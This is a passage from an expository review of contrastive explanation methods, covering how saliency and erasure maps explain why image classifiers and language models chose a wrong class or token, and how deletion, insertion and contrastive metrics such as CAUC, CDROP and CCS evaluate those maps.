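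Motzkus and colleagues give the example of a brambling, a small finch, that a network labelled "junco". To get the right label, the method added an orange chest, changed the feather pattern and made the head blue-grey. Deleting parts of the image could not have shown that the orange chest was missing. They conclude that the photograph lacked features the classifier needed, and that the training set or the model should change to cover such unusual birds.

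Limiting the detectors made the changes easier to follow but less effective. With 20 detectors, the method changed the label to the target for 82 percent of images on one network, compared with 96 percent for an unrestricted version with the same targets. The method also depends on a diffusion model that can reproduce the original image accurately.

Motzkus and colleagues point out that the generator and the classifier were trained on the same photographs, so both could have learned the same shortcut. For example, if most bramblings in those photographs sat on snowy branches, the generator might add snow and the classifier might respond to it. Copying the snow and the orange chest separately into the original photograph would show which one the classifier needed, but not whether it was sensible to rely on it.

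## Explaining wrong words from language models

A language model writes by solving a series of classification problems in which the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the model gives every token a logit and adds one token to the text, often the one with the highest logit. A wrong word is therefore a misclassification, and the methods for images also work here. Users can erase part of the text, run the model again and record how the logits change.

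However, an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of which could sensibly come next.

### Several decisions in one map

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Their slides for a talk on the paper list the decisions that go into this word. It has to be the right part of speech, have the right ending, and name something that dogs do and that a person might want to stop.

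A single-class map mixes the evidence for all these decisions. In this example it mostly highlighted "from", the word just before the gap. "From" matters because it rules out ungrammatical words such as "bark", but it supports "crying" and "walking" just as much as "barking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", the contrastive map highlighted "dog". When they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "walking", the map highlighted "stop".

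Measuring the probability instead of the logit helps less here than in the husky example, where husky was the only serious competitor. In a language model, dozens of tokens may share the remaining probability, so the map compares the chosen token with a blend of them all.

The choice of score still changes the map. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, explained a small language model's answers to 120 questions using a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. The rank correlation was only 0.57 between the logit and log-probability maps, and 0.47 between the log-probability and probability maps, even though a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together.

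Generated text adds another complication because the model reads its own earlier words. In Nguyen's experiment, those words received 29 percent of the total importance, compared with 25 percent for the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone who wants to know which part of the question led to a wrong word could easily conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen recommends holding the earlier output fixed and scoring only the prompt. Doing this also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. With one-at-a-time erasure, the ranking would stay the same, because each token's score depends only on removing that token.

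With only a few classes, naming a competitor often makes little difference to text maps. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, trained several language models to sort texts into two to eight classes. They made single-class and contrastive maps by working backwards through the network, not by erasure. For two classes the maps were almost identical. For five medical professions and eight kinds of animal, the correlations were:

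| Model | Five professions | Eight kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

T5 was the only model that wrote its answer as text, so the label competed with the whole vocabulary. That may be why the competing class mattered more for T5, although its design also differs in other ways. The two kinds of map differed more when the model was less certain, especially for RoBERTa, so comparisons may be most useful for close errors.

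### Contrastive erasure

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to compare two tokens. Two of them use gradients. The third is erasure, the text version of occlusion, which replaces the numbers that represent one input token with zeros. The ordinary erasure score of token $x_i$ is

$$S_E(x_i) = q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that the model chose, *q* is the model's output for it, such as its logit, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token *i* erased. Contrastive erasure subtracts the same quantity for a competing token $y_f$:

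$$S_E^*(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

If *q* is a logit, this is occlusion applied to the logit difference, so shared evidence cancels out. Suppose the logits in the dog example are as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Input | Barking | Crying | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| "From" erased | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
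| "Dog" erased | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| "Stop" erased | 8.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

The scores are then:

| Question | From | Dog | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "barking"? | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Why "barking" rather than "crying"? | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Why "barking" rather than "walking"? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The ordinary map ranks "from" first. Erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking", "crying" and "walking" by about 4 each, so it hardly affects the choice among them. Erasing "dog" puts "crying" ahead of "barking", and erasing "stop" puts "walking" ahead. If the model had made an error, $y_t$ would be the wrong word and $y_f$ the word it should have written.

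Yin and Neubig's largest analysis compared frequent words with 10,000 competitors across hundreds of sentences. They found erasure too slow for this, so they used the gradient methods.

That analysis showed that competing words form groups. When the chosen word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" produced similar maps, because the model used similar evidence to rule them all out. This makes choosing a competitor easier, since other words from the same group should give much the same explanation. The maps also suggested that when GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text had often influenced it.

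### Agreement with known grammatical evidence

Yin and Neubig tested their maps on sentences in which they knew which word should matter. These came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason that "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong. Yin and Neubig ranked the words before the differing word by importance and scored each ranking as 1 divided by the rank of the first word that counted as evidence. A method's average score would be 1 if the evidence always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

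They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both small by today's standards, with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. These are the averages over the 11 types of sentence for which they published scores:

| Model | Random scores | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores did fairly well because the sentences are short. Ordinary erasure was barely better than random. Contrastive erasure improved on it with both models, by more with GPT-Neo.

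The contrastive version did worse on two types of sentence for each model. With GPT-2, both types involved a determiner directly before the noun, as in "that grocery store" rather than "that grocery stores". On the simpler type, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Single-class maps tend to highlight the word just before the prediction, whatever its role, and in many of these sentences that word was the evidence. For most methods, Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of comparing two words grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

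With GPT-Neo, contrastive erasure fell furthest behind ordinary erasure on sentences such as "Even these trucks have often slowed", where the evidence is "even". It scored 0.56, compared with 0.96 for ordinary erasure. This may be because the first token of a text often has a strong effect on a language model's output regardless of the token's meaning, which would give ordinary erasure a high score for the wrong reason.

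This test measures agreement with grammar, which isn't the same as faithfulness. A model might predict "themselves" correctly by relying on "many" instead of "teenagers", and a faithful map would then score lower.

### Can people predict which word the model chose?

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps helped people. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence with two possible next words, such as "son" and "brother", and asked which word GPT-2 had rated more likely. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map, chosen at random. The model was right on half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

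| Explanation | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |

Making erasure contrastive raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If the judgements were split evenly between the five conditions, that is 12 more correct answers out of 800. Accuracy rose by 5 points where the model was wrong but fell by 2 points where it was right.

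The students could hardly predict the model's errors under any condition. Their best result was 52.25 percent, which random guessing on 400 answers would often match, and it was only 4 points better than with no explanation. Yin and Neubig fitted a statistical model to allow for differences between students and word pairs. In that model, the overall benefit of contrastive maps was borderline (p = 0.050), and the effect where GPT-2 was wrong was not significant (p = 0.46). The estimated effect on those sentences was slightly negative even though the raw percentages rose, so the 5-point gain deserves little weight.

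The students rated contrastive erasure useful 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for ordinary erasure. Their opinion of the maps improved far more than their predictions did.

### Erasure against other contrastive methods

Contrastive erasure still has the problems of ordinary erasure. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compared it with four other methods on similar tests. Every method explained the difference between the same two words, so the comparison separates the quality of the method from the choice of target, but it doesn't evaluate single-class maps.

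Two of the methods, Logit and ALTI-Logit, were new. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, builds its prediction in layers, each of which raises or lowers each candidate word's logit. Logit divides these changes among the words at each layer and adds up each word's share. By the later layers, however, the numbers stored for one word also contain information from other words. ALTI-Logit estimates this mixing and traces each contribution back to the original input.

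These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, on the same scale as before and averaged within each group of tests:

| Method | Nine BLiMP sets | Verb agreement over longer distances | Who received the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Logit | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
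| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The last column covers sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the answer is "Evelyn". On these sentences, erasure's score dropped to 0.64 for the largest GPT-2, while the two new methods still scored 1.

Erasure probably does worse when several words carry the same information. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of Yin and Neubig's sentence types because they contained phrases such as "many people have", in which either "many" or "people" shows that the verb should be plural. As with the two patches of snow, erasing either word alone may change nothing. Comparing "have" with "has" doesn't help then, because neither logit changes.

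Ferrando and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model preferred the ungrammatical word. According to ALTI-Logit, the words that should have decided the choice contributed less in those cases than when the model was right. The model gave too little weight to evidence that was in the sentence, as with the stripes on the tiger shark.

### From test sentences to real failures

The grammar tests came with the right and wrong words already chosen. A real failure may occur anywhere in a page of mathematics or a long series of actions by an AI agent, so the investigator first has to find the mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such failures on four standard benchmarks, mostly using Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, but using the larger Qwen3-4B for the agent tasks.

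The first step was to find the first wrong token, the earliest point at which the answer left a correct path. Four other language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87 to 89 percent of cases, but on the exact token in only 56 to 74 percent. The exact position matters because moving the target by one token changes the question that the explanation has to answer.

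The next step was to choose a contrast token, which serves as the competing class:

1. Look at the ten tokens that the model itself rated highest at that position.
2. Pick the highest-ranked one that leads back to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token.
3. If none of them does, try the top ten from a larger model in the same family.
4. If that fails too, look for a suitable token by hand.

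The requirement that the replacement must restore a correct answer is a sensible one. A token can look better than the model's choice and still lead to another wrong answer, in which case the comparison wouldn't explain the failure. But the requirement is strict, and most failures didn't meet it:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No contrast token | First wrong token unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
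| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

The remaining cases were excluded because the model never stopped writing or because the two logits were less than 1 apart. (The published percentages add up to a little over 100 on three of the benchmarks.) Requiring a gap of at least 1 avoids pairs whose order rounding errors could reverse, but it also excludes the errors with the closest logits, which removed 13 percent of the mathematics failures.

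So this approach could not explain 59 to 83 percent of the failures. The remaining failures were unusual because one different token would have corrected the answer. Tan and colleagues point out that some failures build up over several steps and have no single wrong token to explain.

### What the maps revealed

For each usable pair, Tan and colleagues explained the wrong token's logit minus the contrast token's logit. They made the maps with AttnLRP rather than erasure because the agent tasks averaged 12,374 tokens, and erasing one at a time would have taken more than 12,000 runs for each explanation. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes the logit difference backwards through the network. Positive scores mark tokens that favoured the wrong choice, and negative scores mark those that favoured the contrast token. When this map didn't reveal a cause, they also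 traced how the scores moved between layers.

In one failure, a user asked for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and added, "You are not allowed to use any commas". The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, compared with the contrast token "and". It did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues call this failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

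In the opposite pattern, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. One programming task asked for the even digits between two numbers, given in either order. The model wrote "range(a" where it needed "range(min", and the map showed that an earlier "(a" in the prompt had led the model to this error.

The input map alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable failures in instruction following, agent tasks and programming. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even after the layer-by-layer analysis. In one, the model had to continue from "(1.0175)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.4" and wrote "0" instead of "1", although the correct value is about 1.415. The model made a calculation error and wasn't misled by any word in the input, so a map of the input can't show how it went wrong. Tan and colleagues think such cases need an analysis of individual neurons.

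Whether a map "revealed" a cause was a matter of judgement. Two people classified the cases separately and at first agreed on only 47 to 71 percent, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88 percent. The number of cases is also unclear, because the usable rates imply about 145 for instruction following, mathematics and programming together, but an appendix gives a total of 57.

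The token pairs were also useful for comparing models. On the instruction-following failures, larger Qwen3 models usually preferred the contrast token, and the instructions now counted against the error. The importance scores had to become negative overall when the preference reversed, because they roughly add up to the logit difference. The change in the instructions' scores is more informative, since the scores could have changed on other parts of the input instead.

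### Masking the highlighted tokens

Tan and colleagues checked their maps by perturbation. In each of 60 randomly chosen failures, they masked the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Wrong token displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, a similar method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

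Masking fewer than two tokens was enough to change the model's first choice, which is impressive given how long some of the inputs were. But the test, like SEDC, counts any change as a success, so the new first choice could be another wrong token. Tan and colleagues don't report how often the contrast token became the first choice, or how many tokens they would have had to mask at random to change it.

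Masking also can't confirm the most common diagnosis, that the model ignored an instruction. If the model ignored the word "commas", hiding that word won't correct the mistake. Repeating the instruction or making it more prominent would be a better test.

The study didn't test a single-token target. All three methods in the table explain the same logit difference, so the results show that AttnLRP beats a plain gradient, but not that naming a contrast token helps. AttnLRP works like a gradient, so a map for the wrong token alone would take only one more backward pass. The same masking test could then compare the two maps by how often each leads to the contrast token.

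A small check on the choice of contrast token hints at what that comparison might find. For each of 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible contrast tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their conclusions don't depend on the exact contrast token. The overlap may have arisen because the alternatives all belonged to one group, like the female pronouns in Yin and Neubig's analysis. But it could also mean that each map mostly reflects the wrong token and very little of its competitor, in which case a single-token map would have highlighted many of the same words.

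## Testing whether a map separates two classes

A contrastive map can highlight almost the same parts as a single-class map, so its users need to check that those parts determine which of the two classes the classifier chooses. The usual tests can't show this because they measure only one class's score.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests in their RISE paper. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and plots the predicted class's probability as they disappear. If the highest-ranked pixels matter to the prediction, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

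Neither test depends on a person's idea of what should matter. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. Comparing the map with an outline of the car would count the road as a mistake, even if the map correctly showed what the classifier used.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps score better on the deletion test and more spread-out maps score better on the insertion test, which it gives as the reason for RISE's good insertion scores. It treats deletion as the better test because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image.

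The insertion and deletion tests both track the score of a single class. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines this as the class that the model predicted for the original image, even if an altered image gets another label. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) presents a method for explaining misclassifications but still evaluates it with the ordinary single-class tests, on 500 images.

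### A deletion sequence that picks the wrong map

The earlier example with three close classes shows what can go wrong. Region R adds 1.5 to the logits of both the predicted class and the true class. Region S adds 0.5 to the predicted class alone. Suppose that their effects add up when both are hidden:

| Hidden | Probability of predicted class | Probability of true class | Probability of third class | Predicted logit minus true logit |
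|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.280 | 0.378 | 0.342 | −0.3 |
| R and S | 0.128 | 0.173 | 0.700 | −0.3 |

One map ranks R first and another ranks S first. The deletion curve runs through 0.391, 0.195 and 0.128 for the first map, and through 0.391, 0.280 and 0.128 for the second. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.227 and 0.270. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the map that ranks R first does better. It also does better on the insertion test, where a larger area is better, by 0.270 to 0.227.

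But hiding R leaves the predicted class 0.2 ahead of the true class, while hiding S puts the true class ahead. The area under the logit difference is 0.075 for the map that starts with R and −0.175 for the map that starts with S, so the second map is better by this measure.

The same problem occurs with real data. When Zhang and colleagues compared the top class with the runner-up, Grad-CAM scored better on their two-class measure, but the area under the deletion curve stayed at 0.079.

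### Measures that involve a second class

Zhang and colleagues call their measure the **relative drop**. If *P* is a probability before the removal and *P*′ is the probability afterwards, it is

$$RD = (P_c - P'_c) - (P_r - P'_r)$$

Hiding R gives 0.036 and hiding S gives 0.169, which is the right order. R doesn't score exactly zero because these are probabilities, so the third class still affects them.

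The **Class Deviation Score** (CDS) comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. It compares the original image *x* with an altered image *x*′:

$$CDS = \frac{S_c(x) - S_c(x')}{1 + D}$$

Here *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output distribution over all the other classes differs before and after the edit. A high score means that the edit lowered the output for the predicted class and changed the others little. CDS therefore evaluates an altered image, not a map, and does not treat any competing class separately. If an edit raised only the output for the true class, *D* would grow and the score would fall, even though someone explaining an error wants to find exactly that kind of edit.

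Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, proposed two measures based on a contrastive score:

$$s = P_c\,(1 - P_r)$$

This score should fall quickly as pixels disappear. **Contrastive AUC** (CAUC) is the area under its curve, so lower is better. To avoid long stretches of meaningless zeros, it covers only pixels with at least half the map's maximum importance. When comparing several maps, Xie and colleagues stop at the smallest number of such pixels in any of them. **Contrastive drop** (CDROP) uses all of each map's important pixels, but divides the fall in the score by a penalty for their number *m*:

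$$CDROP = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{\log_2\left(1 + \max(m,\tau)/\tau\right)}$$

With τ set at 5 percent of the image, a map that marks 10 percent needs a fall 58 percent larger than a map that marks 5 percent. This penalty reflects how easy a map is for people to read, not how faithful it is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) warns that an explanation can be highly concentrated and entirely wrong.

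The multiplication is a more serious fault because it makes the contrastive score fall whenever the predicted class becomes less probable, even if the true class does too. Hiding R lowers the score from 0.266 to 0.164, and hiding S lowers it only to 0.174, so both CAUC and CDROP rank R, the shared evidence, above S.

Elisha and colleagues also object to the multiplication, and to the cut-off at half the maximum, which they consider unstable for maps without many zeros. Their **Contrastive Contrastivity Score** (CCS) subtracts instead. The map should show why the model chose class *B* over class *A*, and the measure is the area under

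$$P_A - P_B$$

as the most important 10 to 90 percent of the pixels disappear. For an error, *B* is the predicted class and *A* the true class, so a high score means that the removals let the true class pull ahead.

CCS has two weaknesses. First, it measures the gap after deletion, not how much deletion changes it. If *A* is already well ahead, a map that highlights only empty background scores well because removing the background changes nothing. Second, the direction is easy to get wrong. In the paper's experiments, *A* is the predicted class, and an appendix describes contrastive maps that highlight evidence for *A* over *B*. For such a map, a high CCS would mean that the deletion had failed.

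The table applies each measure to a single removal. It uses softmax shares to calculate *D* and assumes that each region covers no more than 5 percent of the image:

| Measure | R hidden | S hidden | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in predicted class's probability | 0.196 | 0.111 | R |
| CDS | 1.19 | 0.50 | R |
| Contrastive score, as in CAUC (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.174 | R |
| CDROP | 0.102 | 0.092 | R |
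| Relative drop | 0.036 | 0.169 | S |
| CCS for one step | −0.035 | 0.098 | S |

A different approach compares two maps. Williamson and colleagues measured how much the maps for the top two classes overlap. *ConEx* (2026) uses a similar contrastivity score, based on the idea that maps for different classes should highlight class-specific parts. Such tests can expose a method that ignores the class, but they don't check whether the highlighted parts affect the classifier's choice.

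### CWOX and the effect of contrast alone

Xie and colleagues developed their measures to test CWOX, which explains all of a model's top classes together. They run the classifier on the training images and list the top classes for each image. They treat each list as a short document and each class as a word, then use a statistical method for finding topics in text to group classes that often appear together. Some groups contain classes that look alike, such as the hare and the wood rabbit, while others contain objects found in the same scene, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard. The screwdriver and the syringe end up close together, although they are far apart in WordNet.

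For a new image, CWOX takes up to five top classes and works in two stages:

1. Make a map for each group and subtract the map for all the other groups. This shows where each group's object is.
2. Within each group, make a map for each class and subtract the map for the rest of the group. Keep only the area found in the first stage.

After both subtractions, it discards negative values. In a photograph of a cello and a guitar, it grouped cello with violin, and two kinds of guitar with banjo. The first stage separated the right side of the picture from the left. The second stage marked the bottom of the instrument's body as evidence for "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings as evidence for "violin".

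The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. Xie and colleagues applied several kinds of contrast to the same base explainer, the method that makes the underlying single-class maps. These are the results for ResNet50, with CAUC in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths:

| Maps | Grad-CAM, CAUC | Grad-CAM, CDROP | RISE, CAUC | RISE, CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate single-class maps | 7.54 | 6.84 | 5.18 | 8.19 |
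| Subtract all other top classes | 7.19 | 7.01 | 4.65 | 8.35 |
| Multiply by the inverse of their map | 7.68 | 5.22 | 4.96 | 7.01 |
| Two-stage CWOX | 5.78 | 8.21 | 4.08 | 8.97 |

Comparing the first two rows best isolates the effect of contrast, because they differ mainly in the subtraction. Across both networks, subtracting the other classes improved CAUC by 5 to 10 percent and CDROP by about 0.5 to 2.5 percent. These gains are small but consistent, and they may understate the benefit because removing shared evidence also improves both scores.

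Contrast can also make a map worse. Multiplying by the inverse of the competing map gave a lower CDROP than using no contrast at all, for both networks and both base explainers. (The paper's discussion at one point says that subtraction did worse than multiplication, but its tables show the opposite.)

Two-stage CWOX gained much more, improving CAUC by 17 to 25 percent and CDROP by 8 to 20 percent over separate maps. But besides changing the contrast, its second stage ignores everything outside the group's area. According to the supplement by Xie and colleagues, it also takes Grad-CAM maps from an earlier, more detailed layer and uses different masks for RISE. The test also compares classes within the same groups that CWOX uses. So only part of the larger gain can be due to a better choice of competing class.

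A second experiment kept the two-stage contrast and changed the base explainer. On ResNet50, CDROP was 8.97 for RISE, 8.01 for Grad-CAM (slightly different from the 8.21 in the main experiment) and 4.89 for LIME. LIME also had the worst CAUC. In the second stage, it used smaller superpixels but only 1,000 samples, down from 3,000, so noise may have contributed to its poor scores. LIME was a poor base for CWOX, but the experiment can't show whether contrast helped LIME because it had no single-class LIME map for comparison.

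The groups can also make an error harder to explain. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a gown "hoopskirt", with a probability of 0.54 against 0.22 for "gown". The single-class Grad-CAM maps for "hoopskirt", "gown" and "groom" were almost the same. CWOX highlighted the large skirt for "hoopskirt", which seems sensible. But it put "gown" in a group with "groom", so its detailed map for "gown" shows what distinguishes the gown from the groom. In another error, the true class, "padlock", wasn't among the top five, so CWOX didn't compare anything with it. Comparing the predicted and true classes directly would avoid both problems.

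### Contrast through a slightly altered image

The method of Wang and colleagues, called Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE), doesn't subtract one class's map from another's. To explain why the model chose *c* over *r*, it searches for a small change to the image that minimises

$$S_c(x')^2 - S_r(x')^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

The last term is the mean squared change in the logits of all the other classes. The search limits the total change to the image, much as an adversarial attack does. CCE then makes Grad-CAM-style maps of the competing class for the original and altered images. Where the altered image's map is stronger, the difference goes into a "negative" map of features that favour the competing class, and where it is weaker, into a "positive" map.

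For a flamingo compared with a spoonbill, the negative map highlighted the head and the positive map highlighted the body, while the two ordinary Grad-CAM maps looked alike. But the altered image may differ from the original only by faint noise. The maps show how the network's features respond to that noise, so covering the highlighted head might have a different effect.

Apart from a study with 100 participants, Wang and colleagues evaluated CCE's explanations with three automatic tests. One was a check that the maps change when the network's learned numbers are replaced by random ones, which they did. The others were CDS and the insertion and deletion tests. On ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, the CDS results were:

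| Way of altering the image | CDS |
|---|---|
| CCE | 5.96 |
| EP, which optimises a mask | 4.43 |
| Random noise | 1.14 |
| PPE, another counterfactual method | 0.74 |
| PGD, an adversarial attack | 0.67 |

CCE's search holds the other classes' logits steady, and CDS penalises changes to the other classes, so a high score was likely. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for the result. PGD's low score is another reason for caution about the measure, since random noise scored higher even though it isn't aimed at any class.

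The insertion and deletion tests covered a single class, using a version of CCE that answers only "why *c*?" Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gave CCE a small lead, with 40.1 compared with 38.2 for RISE and 37.6 for Grad-CAM. None of these experiments measured whether removing the regions in a "*c* rather than *r*" map would change how the model scores *c* relative to *r*.

### Sorting maps by question

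Elisha and colleagues sort maps by reference frame, which is either a single class or a comparison, and by granularity, which is either one class or a group. "Why husky?" and "why dog?" have the same reference frame but different granularity. Besides CCS, they propose three measures for questions about groups.

They tested ten methods, five on convolutional networks and five on vision transformers. (One of them, IIA, appears in both lists, so there are nine different methods.) The experiments covered two networks of each type and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. The competing class was the highest-scoring other class in the predicted class's WordNet group. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

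| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CAUC (lower is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 |

IIA, which adds up gradients across several of a network's layers, had the highest CCS for every network and set of photographs. It scored about 25 on the convolutional networks and about 20 on the transformers. Elisha and colleagues conclude that single-class tests are insufficient, although CCS and deletion rank these five methods almost identically, with only two pairs of adjacent methods swapping places.

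The study can't show whether contrast improves a map, because it measured CCS using a contrastive version of every method, usually one that explains the difference between two classes' scores. The results therefore help users choose a base method once they have decided to compare two classes. A better test would also measure the CCS of ordinary Grad-CAM maps on the same images.

Scores on the group measures were mostly much higher than CCS scores, and Elisha and colleagues infer that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This doesn't follow, because the measures have different formulas. One group measure averages the fall in probability over at least five classes. That average can't exceed 20 percent, but the published scores for IIA on ResNet-50 are about 46, so they must be on some other scale.

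### Circular tests and replaced pixels

A test of contrast favours methods designed to produce the same contrast, as happened with the relative drop and the bird-blurring test. This is acceptable if the question is "why wolf rather than husky?", because a map that does badly on the difference between those two classes is a bad answer, however well it does on "wolf" alone. But scoring best on such a test is weak evidence that a method is more faithful in general.

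Researchers can also use circular reasoning when they judge the measures. Elisha and colleagues were surprised that IIA came only third on CDROP, and took this as a sign that CDROP may be unreliable. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop IIA. CDROP does have faults, but one method's low rank isn't evidence of them. A planted cue, such as the grey square in the digit experiment, is a better check on a measure because the right answer is known in advance.

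Every deletion test also has to replace the missing pixels, and the replacement alone may change the label. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) notes that predictions change with the usual replacements even when the removed pixels are chosen at random. Its test uses inpainting instead, and separates real explanations from random ones more clearly. Naming a second class doesn't stop the replacement from changing the label, as the blacked-out brain scan showed.

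The choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) derives a case in which only methods that return a linear model's weights get the best possible deletion score. If the test replaced each feature with zero instead, removing a feature would lower the model's output by its weight times its value, so the best ranking of features would usually be different. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels but report similar trends with blurring, noise and inpainting, which makes their ranking of methods more believable.

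Finally, most of these results are averages from which we can learn little about errors. Williamson and colleagues kept only correct predictions, and Elisha and colleagues mostly treated the model's top class as the truth. In a supplement, Zhang and colleagues show cases where both Grad-CAM and their contrastive version highlighted large areas outside the object. They found this often happened when the classifier was wrong.

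### Checking one explanation of one error

Someone with a single misclassified image doesn't need an average over thousands of others. They can test the map directly:

1. Record the predicted and true classes' logits for the intact image.
2. Hide the regions that the map says favour the predicted class, a few at a time and in order of importance. After each step, record the difference between the two logits and the class that now ranks first.
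3. Do the same using the ordinary single-class map, hiding the same area at each step. If the difference falls just as fast, naming the true class has added little.
4. Repeat with 19 random orders of similar-sized regions. A map no better than random would beat all 19 only one time in 20.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different filling, preferably one that played no part in making the map. An occlusion map made with grey squares already contains the result of hiding each region in grey, so the first step of a grey deletion test adds nothing new.
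6. Starting again from the intact image, hide the regions that the map says favour the true class. The predicted class's lead should grow.

If the difference falls below zero but a third class ranks first, the map still marks evidence that favoured the predicted class over the true one, but perturbing that evidence doesn't correct the label.

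## Whether the maps help people understand a model's mistakes

A map can correctly mark the regions that determine a model's choice between two classes and still not help the person looking at it. To test whether maps help, researchers give people a task with and without them. Some studies ask people to predict the model's output. Others ask them to detect either a single wrong prediction or a fault in the whole model, such as relying on snow to identify wolves. A few test whether people learn to classify the images themselves, for example by telling two species apart. These tasks measure different things, since someone could learn to predict that a model will call every husky in the snow a wolf without learning how to tell huskies from wolves.

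### Guessing the wrong label

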